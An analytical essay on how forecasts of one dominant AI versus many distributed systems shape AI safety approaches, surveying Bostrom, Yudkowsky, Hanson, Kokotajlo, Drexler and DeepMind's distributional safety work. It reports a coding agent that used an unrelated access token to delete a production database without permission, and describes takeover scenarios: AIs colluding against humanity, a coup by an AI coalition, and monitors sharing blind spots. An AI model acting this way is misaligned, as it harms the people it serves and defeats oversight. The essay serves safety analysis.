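# One dominant AI or many: how forecasts of where capability will sit shape approaches to AI safety

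## Two approaches to AI safety and the forecasts behind them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. People in the field disagree about what needs to be made safe. Many focus on a single AI system, which they treat as a separate decision-maker, and ask how to train it, limit what it can reach, monitor it and switch it off. This approach can be called single-agent control. Others consider the various models together with the firms that run them, the people who supervise them and the rules that apply to everybody. Their approach, which can be called whole-system design, tries to keep this whole arrangement safe even if part of it fails.

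Most of the time nobody has to choose between the two, as an ordinary accident shows.

### One deleted database, two repairs

In late April 2026, a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it was doing a routine job in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without asking, it searched the company's code, found an access token in a file unrelated to the job, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour disruption.

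Single-agent control would fix the agent. Anthropic could train the model to halt when credentials fail, Cursor could require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything, and a second program could monitor the agent's commands as it issues them and stop it.

Whole-system design would change what surrounds the agent rather than count on a better agent. Railway did roughly this after recovering the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported Railway's explanation that a delete command sent through its programming interface had until that week run immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway then applied its 48-hour delay to more deletions. A delay works the same way whether the command comes from Claude, a rival's model, a thief or a tired employee. Backups with a second provider would help for the same reason.

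The dispute over blame also extended beyond the agent. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, while much of the internet blamed Crane.

PocketOS can make both repairs at little cost, but the choice gets harder as agents get stronger. A strong enough agent could talk Railway's staff into lifting the delay and then break into the second provider as well. Such an agent could get past any outside safeguard, so most of the effort ought to go into the agent's own aims. But if ten thousand middling agents from a dozen firms all used the same host, perfecting one would leave 9,999 unchanged, while the delay would cover them all. Money and talent for safety work are limited, so it matters a good deal which of these situations a person expects.

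### The forecasts and their vocabulary

The single-system forecast is that one AI system, or one project's systems acting together, will become capable enough to override everyone else. The distributed forecast is that capability will stay spread across many models, firms and people, with none able to override the rest.

Writers on the subject call an outcome unipolar if one dominant actor shapes it, and multipolar if several actors who must reckon with each other do. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies both terms to nations instead, so readers can easily think two authors disagree when one is writing about AIs and the other about governments.

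An outcome would be unipolar if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail against all opposition and keep that position. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as "a position of unrivaled dominance" and cautions that the United States would not gain it merely by reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a week before China. The size of the gap matters, and China would probably keep its standing if its systems always remained nearly as good.

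A gap between a leader and a follower can be expressed as a lag, the time the follower needs to reach a capability level the leader has already reached. If the leader gets there in January and the follower in July, the lag is six months. Whether six months is long depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Six months is a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff, but if the takeoff lasts four months, the leader finishes two months before the follower begins. The word "takeoff" doesn't imply a particular speed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started", but he also expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

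An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models matter to both forecasts because, after a release, followers with enough computing power have at least that model's capability whatever the leader does next, and nobody can undo the release.

The term *singleton* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The term causes more confusion than the others because people often take it to mean a single all-powerful machine. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because agents do better by following it than by breaking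 it. Bostrom added that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals.

The number of AI systems can therefore differ from the number of powers at the top. Billions of AIs under one effectively enforced treaty would amount to a singleton, whereas two superintelligences controlled by two hostile states would make a multipolar world, and perhaps a very dangerous one. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. He thought a decisive technological lead could produce one, but he also pointed to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. A person can accept that argument from history without accepting the single-system forecast.

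### The claim, and what would make a forecast a crux

The claim examined here is that people's preferred approach to AI safety often follows from a forecast they have not stated. Someone who works on single-agent control may be assuming that one AI will become decisively capable, while someone who works on whole-system design may be assuming that nothing will ever be strong enough to override the system.

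In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that safety research has concentrated on individual systems, "resting on the assumption" that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any task people routinely do) will arrive as a single entity. They list the standard safety methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They grant that these methods would be appropriate if AGI first appeared as one agent inside one institution, because the institution could then test the agent, correct it and add safeguards before deployment.

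Some researchers worry that general capability could arise from many narrower agents working together, with no single agent having it alone. This idea, called patchwork AGI, has roots in Eric Drexler's earlier model of AI as a set of services. No single institution would then have the whole system available to test. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the same hypothesis and adds that keeping each agent within its own constraints does not guarantee that the collective will be safe.

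Another possible explanation for the pattern is that each organization works on what it can influence. A laboratory can retrain its own model but has no authority over cloud hosts or courts, and a regulator is in roughly the opposite position. Tomašev and colleagues want system-level governance alongside safeguards on each agent, so a person's choice of method is weak evidence of what that person expects to happen. Whether the claim is often true needs to be tested case by case.

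A forecast is a crux in a disagreement about AI safety if changing the forecast would change the conclusion. Many beliefs that people bring up in an argument are not cruxes, because people could drop them and still recommend the same thing. We can check whether a forecast is a crux by supposing it is false and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's capabilities stay roughly where they are. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit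 buildings with air filters and pathogen sensors. The attack might then partly fail, and even a good chance of partial failure could deter it.

Buterin argues that without that assumption, opposing open-weight models becomes riskier, because spreading the technology keeps defenders within reach of the leader. Racing to beat China also becomes riskier, because a dominant power is then a source of danger instead of a buffer against it. He still supports slowing the development of superintelligence, alignment work (making AI systems more likely to do good things and less likely to do bad ones), and transparency rules for laboratories. His positions on open weights and racing therefore depend on the forecast, but his support for slowing down does not.

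His replacement forecast also has a weak point, because defenders may have the means to counter a harm and still not use them in time. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked why, if defence keeps pace with harm, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

People who share a forecast do not always agree on what to do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, which is why some Americans want to race for it. They conclude that this premise makes racing self-defeating, because a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy.

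### Altman's remarks of October 2026

The people who build these systems are considering this question. On 29 October 2026 the podcast Cheeky Pint published an interview with Sam Altman titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). In *AI*, a newsletter post about the interview, Parekh (2026) quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with a trillion IQ. His reason was that society, for all its flaws, is robust because many people keep each other in check. He had worried that AI would tend towards one centralized mind, but now saw teams of agents that check and compete with each other as a more promising direction.

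Altman's vision of a trillion AIs is mostly a preference and only slightly a forecast, so it doesn't show that such a future is likely. He also did not give up on controlling individual AIs. By Parekh's account, he thought isolating powerful models works up to a point and monitoring them works beyond that point, but developers eventually need to be confident that the models want people to stay in charge.

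Parekh goes further than Altman and treats having many AIs as the safety feature, arguing that one AI among billions could no more take over the world than one human could. That follows only if the AIs are reasonably independent. If they share a model, training or a supplier, many could fail in the same way at once, which is known as correlated failure.

Earlier in the month, Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about where AI might lead. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. The details come from two unnamed people who knew what he had said, so they deserve some caution.

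- An international inspectorate, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would examine the most advanced developers and hold them to safety rules.
- Under what Altman called the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge or do their frontier research through one body, which would supply models to participating countries.
- Under the "Eliezer plan", after the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one firm would build AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

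The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman favoured the inspectorate and said of the single-firm ending, "Obviously I think that one's terrible". The labels slightly misrepresent the people they are named after. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, notes that Yudkowsky used burning GPUs to illustrate how drastic an act would have to be, and explained that he was not proposing it. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body to which firms would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

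Each endgame depends on a forecast. The single-firm ending works only if a decisive strategic advantage is attainable. The merger deliberately creates one dominant project, and much then depends on single-agent control of whatever that project builds. An inspectorate needs several developers to stay close enough together and move slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. If it could halt any of them, it would also start to look like a singleton in Bostrom's sense, one made of officials and rules.

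Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI had to pick a direction within a year without losing ground to competitors in the meantime. It is unclear from this remark alone whether he believes a lead in AI can be decisive. A chief executive could say the same thing either way, because a company that falls behind loses customers and investors even if leads are never decisive, and might lose everything if they can be.

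The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees some protection in a large lead, which Buterin sees as the danger. Writing in December 2026 about sudden advances in breaking encryption, Mowshowitz thought some new AI capabilities could be terrifying, especially if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*).

Judging a safety proposal by the forecast behind it should start with what each forecast assumes, because a bare expectation that "one system will win" cannot be tested against evidence. The next step is to define what counts as one system, since a million copies of the same model might be one or a million. Analysts can then measure how widely capability is spread, calculate whether a given lead would be decisive, and project whether leads will grow or shrink. Whether many systems would be safer than one is a separate question, and a person could be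 confident that capability will be distributed and still dread that outcome. The last step is to assume each forecast is true in turn and work out what the proposal would still accomplish.

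## What the forecast of one dominant system assumes

The single-system forecast sounds like one prediction, but a person who holds it is accepting at least six claims:

1. AI speeds up its own improvement, because better systems do more of the work of building the next ones.
2. The gains stay with the project that makes them instead of spreading through sales, publication, leaks and theft.
3. The leader pulls ahead faster than anyone else can copy it.
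4. Superior capability turns into power over the political and physical world.
5. The system pursues its aims as one agent, so its copies and components do not work against each other.
6. The system, or whoever owns it, uses the advantage.

The claims partly support each other. If self-improvement took a weekend, rivals would have little time to steal anything, so the leader would keep its gains almost by default, whereas over ten years it would need some other way to keep them. Several writers have tried to keep the conclusion while weakening one of the claims.

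### Runaway growth, local or shared

The claim about self-improvement is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation there, but Good's full sentence, included in an extract on Gizmodo, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

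Good's passage contains nothing about rivals, and it would apply equally well to an intelligence explosion in which a thousand firms took part. It also does not specify how fast the explosion would happen, since a machine that can design a better one might need ten years to do it.

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI growth in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected machines to eventually do most of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

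Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, sells almost nothing, and plans to stay closed until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

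Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not improved the most important part, the toolmakers' brains. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that makes the improvements. He thought its gains would stay local because AI programs of the time shared almost nothing they had learned. A change that helps one program is useless to another with a different design, so a system can modify itself far more easily than it can sell the modification.

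Yudkowsky's observation that learned content did not pass between AI projects ready-made no longer holds, because developers now download open-weight models and train them further. He also doubted that AI would arrive as many narrow specialists able to match a person only collectively. That view has held up better, since today's leading models are generalists.

Hanson also estimated how much an AI would have to grow to take over the world. He reasoned that, with roughly ten billion people in the world, the AI would have to become about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and that it would presumably start far below one person. He put the total growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, which is at least 66 doublings (he said sixty). If this happened in a week, the AI's capability would double every two and a half hours, whereas the world economy takes a couple of decades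 to double.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect the whole climb to take a week. He imagined some years of development up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), and more growth after that. He also wrote that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion took two years. Growth of two to six orders of magnitude in two years means doubling every five to sixteen weeks, which is still extraordinary but much easier to believe than Hanson's version.

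A slower timetable gives others more time to stop the leader. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of". The leader would therefore rely heavily on secrecy in a two-year explosion, whereas speed alone would protect it in a one-week explosion.

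When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Hanson argued from history. Edinburgh had an early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Farming spread about half through the first farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying them. Only the first humans displaced nearly everyone else, which Hanson thought happened because the groups had so few ways to share what they knew. He still granted that Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right and that somebody ought to work on that possibility.

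In Hanson's later description of the scenario, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), a small team starts with resources "that are tiny on a global scale". The leading laboratories of 2026 don't fit that description, since they use some of the largest data centres in the world. Starting with large resources shortens the climb to dominance that Hanson found so implausible, and makes the project much harder to hide.

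### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) framed the dispute as a comparison between how long the takeoff lasts and how far the nearest follower lags behind the leader. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly complete its takeoff before anyone else began theirs. In a slow one, several projects would probably advance at the same time, and none would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

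To estimate the lag between leader and follower, Bostrom looked at cold-war technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States put a man in space about three weeks after the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought that globalization and surveillance might shorten such lags, but probably not eliminate them. Even a follower who can see everything the leader does may need months to switch to a better approach.

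This comparison makes the forecast much easier to debate, because a person can believe in self-improving AI and still reject a single winner. But it considers only the lag before the takeoff and leaves open how that lag changes once every project speeds up. Kaj Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), listed some conditions that could hold followers back for longer: a breakthrough that other researchers would struggle to guess, hardware that few can afford, or regulation that allows only a few projects. Without such conditions, he thought competition made a lasting single-AI scenario fairly unlikely.

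### Kokotajlo's slow takeoff with one winner

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even in a takeoff lasting years, which seems to favour several projects. He accepted for the sake of argument the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought there was still at least a 30% chance in that case that one project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

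He began with warfare, where iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it moves a hundred times faster.

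Next he had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use published discoveries, but only the project that made a hoarded discovery can use it. The leader can therefore use everything published plus its own hoard, which is the largest and keeps growing.

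Leaks might give rivals the leader's secrets, but Kokotajlo didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also didn't think a lack of income would force the leader to sell its secrets, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept covering the losses.

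The other projects could unite and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as one project with a decisive advantage. This keeps the conclusion that one project would dominate, but mostly by changing what "one project" means. A coalition of most of the world's developers would be very different from a single laboratory, and people would have quite different reasons to fear it.

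The strongest reply came from Kokotajlo himself, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), written about a year later. He explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leading project has 300 useful ideas that nobody else has, and developers outside it find 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the others can find 300 ideas in less than four months, so the same hoard gives a lead of only 0.3 years. By Kokotajlo's estimate, the leader needs a three-year lead at the faster pace, so it would have to hoard 3,000 ideas.

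He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the time between them stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

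Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong, but he didn't entirely give up its conclusion. He thought a decisive advantage would still be likely if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, rather than fighting it. The company's own AIs would probably have taken over the company first.

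I think the correction seriously weakens the version of the forecast in which a leader wins by hoarding alone. A leader that gets most of its ideas from everyone else has to progress faster and faster to keep the same lead in months. The forecast is more plausible if the leader's own AI does most of the leader's research, because the acceleration then happens largely inside one firm.

### From a lead to power

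A project that gets far ahead still has to turn its lead into power over people who may have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them, and others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

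Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is very hard. If a rival can launch 500 warheads, a defence that stops 99% of them still lets five through.

These doubts apply most directly to one government using AI against another. Retaliation deters a government because it has cities to lose. An AI acting for itself would have data centres and power stations to lose, but it might have copies elsewhere, and nobody knows whether it would weigh the losses as a government does. It also might not need to fight openly. Hanson gets his figure of ten orders of magnitude by assuming that a conqueror must be more powerful than everybody else combined, but Kokotajlo notes that small groups often gain control of much larger ones.

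Copies of the system would also have to work together, because thousands of copies working against each other would be much easier to stop. Sotala thought that AIs from one developer could share goals and coordinate better than any human group, in which case many collaborating AIs would differ only in degree from one AI with many parts.

The forecast also assumes that whoever gains the advantage will use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom discussed that case and thought an AI might be less hesitant than a government, because caution, confusion and internal disagreement restrain people. Patell and Guest worry about human owners as well. A government that sincerely promises restraint today may have different leaders, or leaders who want different things, by the time it has overwhelming power.

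### Two recent versions of the argument

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, are the two best-known recent statements of the danger. They use these claims quite differently.

| Claim | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own improvement | Essential. Each AI at OpenBrain, a fictional American firm, does more of the research on the next. | Helpful but not essential. The AI in the book's story holds off from making itself smarter for a while, in case its aims change. |
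| The gains stay with the leader | Partly. OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the firm, but China steals one. | Not needed. The warning covers anyone who builds a superintelligence. |
| The leader pulls ahead | Yes, though its Chinese rival is only months behind. | Not needed for the general argument. |
| Capability becomes power | Yes, through political influence, robot factories and finally biological weapons. | Yes. The authors argue this at length. |
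| The system acts as one agent | Yes within OpenBrain, where many copies of an AI pursue a shared plan. | Yes in the story, where copies of one AI work together. |
| Somebody uses the advantage | The AI does in one ending. In the other, a small committee of people ends up in charge. | The AI does, because people are in the way of what it wants. |

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain at humanity's expense and build a common successor. The scenario therefore has two powerful AIs until quite late, and their rivalry gives both governments a reason to keep developing AI when they ought to stop. Buterin's objection that the scenario assumes the rest of the world stands still is stronger when applied to the humans defending themselves than to the second AI.

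In 2008, Yudkowsky also considered a scenario in which many AIs traded improvements and grew together. He still thought "The humans are not out of the woods," because the AIs could install each other's improvements but people could not install them in their own brains. Humanity would be like a country in which nobody can invest. Although Yudkowsky vigorously defended the view that growth would be local, his pessimism never depended entirely on it.

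### Why single-agent control follows

People usually make technology safe by repairing it after it fails. When PocketOS temporarily lost its data, Railway changed its delete command. It could do that because it still controlled its own servers. If all six claims hold, the first serious failure of the leading AI could leave nobody able to make such a repair, because rival AIs, courts, armies and cloud hosts would all be too weak to correct it.

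In 2008 Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear reactor. In a mass of plutonium slightly past the critical point, the neutron output can double in a tenth of a second, which leaves a person standing nearby no time to learn from the mistake. He wanted researchers to understand that "a single misstep could be fatal". In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue that developers can experiment on an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but get only one attempt at making it behave safely once it is strong enough to do so. Developers therefore need to get the system's aims right, or find limits that it cannot escape, before it reaches that point. This approach is single-agent control, and on these assumptions outside arrangements are valuable mainly because they give developers more time to achieve it.

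The argument makes one AI's aims the central problem but doesn't show that anyone can control them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody currently can, so they call for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction with a later policy roadmap, "AI 2040". As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to delay superintelligence. The single-system forecast can therefore lead people who take it very seriously to propose rules for everybody, an approach much closer to whole-system design.

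Good containment may make a single dominant system less likely. Sotala pointed out that if the first AI stays confined while its makers study it, other projects have time to catch up.

### Irreversible harm without dominance

The case for single-agent control requires only that one system could do irreversible harm, which is a weaker premise than the six claims together. A system that could dominate the world could do such harm, but so could a system without that ability. For example, an AI might kill a billion people by releasing an engineered pathogen and then lose every later contest with governments and other AIs.

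The weaker premise requires the AI to use its capability for destruction, which is generally easier than using it to establish lasting rule, and defenders to be too slow or too poorly prepared to stop it. It doesn't require the leader to keep the gains to itself or widen its lead.

If only the leading AI can ever become decisive, making that AI safe is nearly the whole task, and it could perhaps restrain everyone else afterwards. If many systems can do irreversible harm, a follower that reaches the same capability six months later is just as dangerous, and after that so is anyone with a good enough open-weight model. Even with perfect control of one AI, somebody would have to apply controls to every other system above the dangerous level, which takes laws, inspections and defences that work when an individual control fails. Someone who argues for single-agent control from the weaker premise,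 that many systems can do irreversible harm, therefore has a strong reason to want whole-system design too.

Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag is about dominance, as is Kokotajlo's 2019 argument. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo had shifted his attention from decisive advantages to points of no return. He thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of one of Christiano's scenarios, in which many automated systems fail together. In the discussion below the review, he described powerful AIs forming a coalition and launching a coup. That could happen without any single AI being stronger than all the others, and people would still lose control for good.

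Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would take over completely, but their central argument, that humanity would get no second attempt, requires only that an AI could kill everyone. *AI 2027* relies more heavily on dominance, since its AIs gain control of the economy before they kill people. Hanson thought even a local intelligence explosion improbable, but his objections have little bearing on whether a system that could not take over could still cause a catastrophe.

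Rendall and colleagues use both premises. They warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could put itself at the top of the international order, and that a race could start a war. Such a war doesn't require anyone to have a decisive advantage or even be close to one. Patell and Guest make the same point about American AI, arguing that a rival government may attack first if it believes its survival is at stake, even if the advantage it fears is technically impossible.

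## What the forecast of many systems assumes

People who expect capability to stay spread out can still expect AI to progress quickly. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest early case for something like the distributed forecast. Like Good and Yudkowsky, he thought automated research could produce an intelligence explosion, but he disagreed with them about what would do the improving.

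### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how AI researchers work. They pick a problem, decide what would count as a solution, and run an automated search for a system that does well. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these steps too, so research will speed up as people automate one after another. Each round of research uses the better tools built in the last, so no machine has to rewrite itself for this to happen.

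This research produces what Drexler called services. Rohin Shah's summary of the report (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. In Drexler's main example, translation, a superhuman system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but it takes in one text, puts out another and stops. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would not lead it to make plans about the world.

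Drexler argued that a collection of limited services could together amount to general intelligence, because building a new service is also a task. If a hospital needed something that no existing service could do, a service-building service could interpret the request, ask questions, and then build, test and monitor a new system. Over time, the collection could come to cover every task. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

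He expected people to keep making the most important decisions. In markets and on battlefields, fast reactions may be valuable enough that people hand tactical control to AI despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave people more time to evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it, so he saw little competitive pressure to hand these decisions to AI.

The model does not specify who would own the services. Drexler thought it was compatible with strong centralization, and that accelerating progress could lead to it. If one firm owned every service, everyone else would face a dominant project, even if none of the firm's machines was an all-purpose agent. The services model therefore supports the distributed forecast only if the services also have many owners.

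Drexler revised some of this in response to language models. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but after GPT-4 he acknowledged that one general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them. But he noted that developers still adapt general models to particular roles, which makes them cheaper and more reliable. He also knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable combination of focused ones.

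Others thought Drexler's model needed a larger correction. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the post, the report gave the impression that each task in the economy would have its own model, trained from scratch. A LessWrong commenter on the post went further and argued that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

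The commenter was right that AI systems increasingly share a starting point. A thousand services built on one foundation model do different jobs, but a flaw in that model could cause many of them to fail together.

### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues assume that agents can already use tools and talk to each other. Their patchwork AGI would also need agents with complementary skills, which can come from different tools or from the software built around each model. Businesses would need a reason to use several agents, and the researchers think cost provides one. They argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. They expect custom specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper.

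The agents also have to find each other and exchange work. Shared standards make this possible, such as the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools. Finally, an agent called an orchestrator can divide up a large task and assign the parts, allowing a loose network of agents to complete it.

Their example is a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
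2. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four could have produced the report alone. But the example doesn't require four different models, because B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all of those tools to one agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a group may be copies of a single model. Stronger evidence for the hypothesis would be a task that a group of agents can do but that each agent fails alone, even with all the tools.

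If general capability emerges from many systems, it would look roughly like groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of thinking to count as general. It might go unnoticed at first. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly make an existing network far more capable. The network could include people, hired for narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives.

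For such a world to stay distributed and governable, at least four things have to be true:

1. Specialists stay cheaper than one general model, even after somebody pays to coordinate them.
2. Tasks stay bounded, so that agents finish a job instead of pursuing an open-ended goal.
3. No orchestrator becomes the real decision-maker.
4. Institutions keep pace with the growth of the network.

### Why whole-system design follows

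If these premises hold, all four agents in the example could pass every safety test a laboratory has, and the tests would still not measure what the agents can do together. Rules about how agents connect, pay each other and prove who they are would apply to all agents, including those not yet built. People could also learn from failures, because other agents, firms and courts would still be strong enough to stop an agent that went wrong.

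Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for markets where agents trade with each other. The last column of the table shows how each layer applies to the financial report.

| Layer | Main measures | In the financial report |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A partly sealed environment, identities tied to legal owners, deposits that agents can lose, and automatic halts | Agent A puts down a deposit and forfeits it if an independent AI overseer finds that it was negligent. |
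| Baseline agent safety | Each agent must resist manipulation, stay within its own limits and stop when told | Agent B ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in a news page. |
| Monitoring | People and software watch the network, test it with attacks and trace failures to their causes | Overseers investigate if the four agents become a permanent group that takes on ever broader work. |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, common standards and limits on concentrated power | The owners are liable for a false report, and their insurer charges more if they skip checks. |

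The market layer contains the most unusual ideas. One is a tax on harm that agents do to each other. If an agent fills a shared database with material that is 95% redundant, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate, so the agent would pay a high fee to add it. Another idea is circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that could raise transaction costs for a few overactive agents or pause nearly all activity.

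The second layer requires that each agent be controllable on its own before it can enter the system. Accepting the whole proposal therefore still means solving much of the problem that worries Yudkowsky, although a single failure would matter less.

How much danger gets past the layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, together they miss one in 10,000 when their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten when they all miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues state that independence is a condition, but they also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, and an AI overseer built on the same model could share them too.

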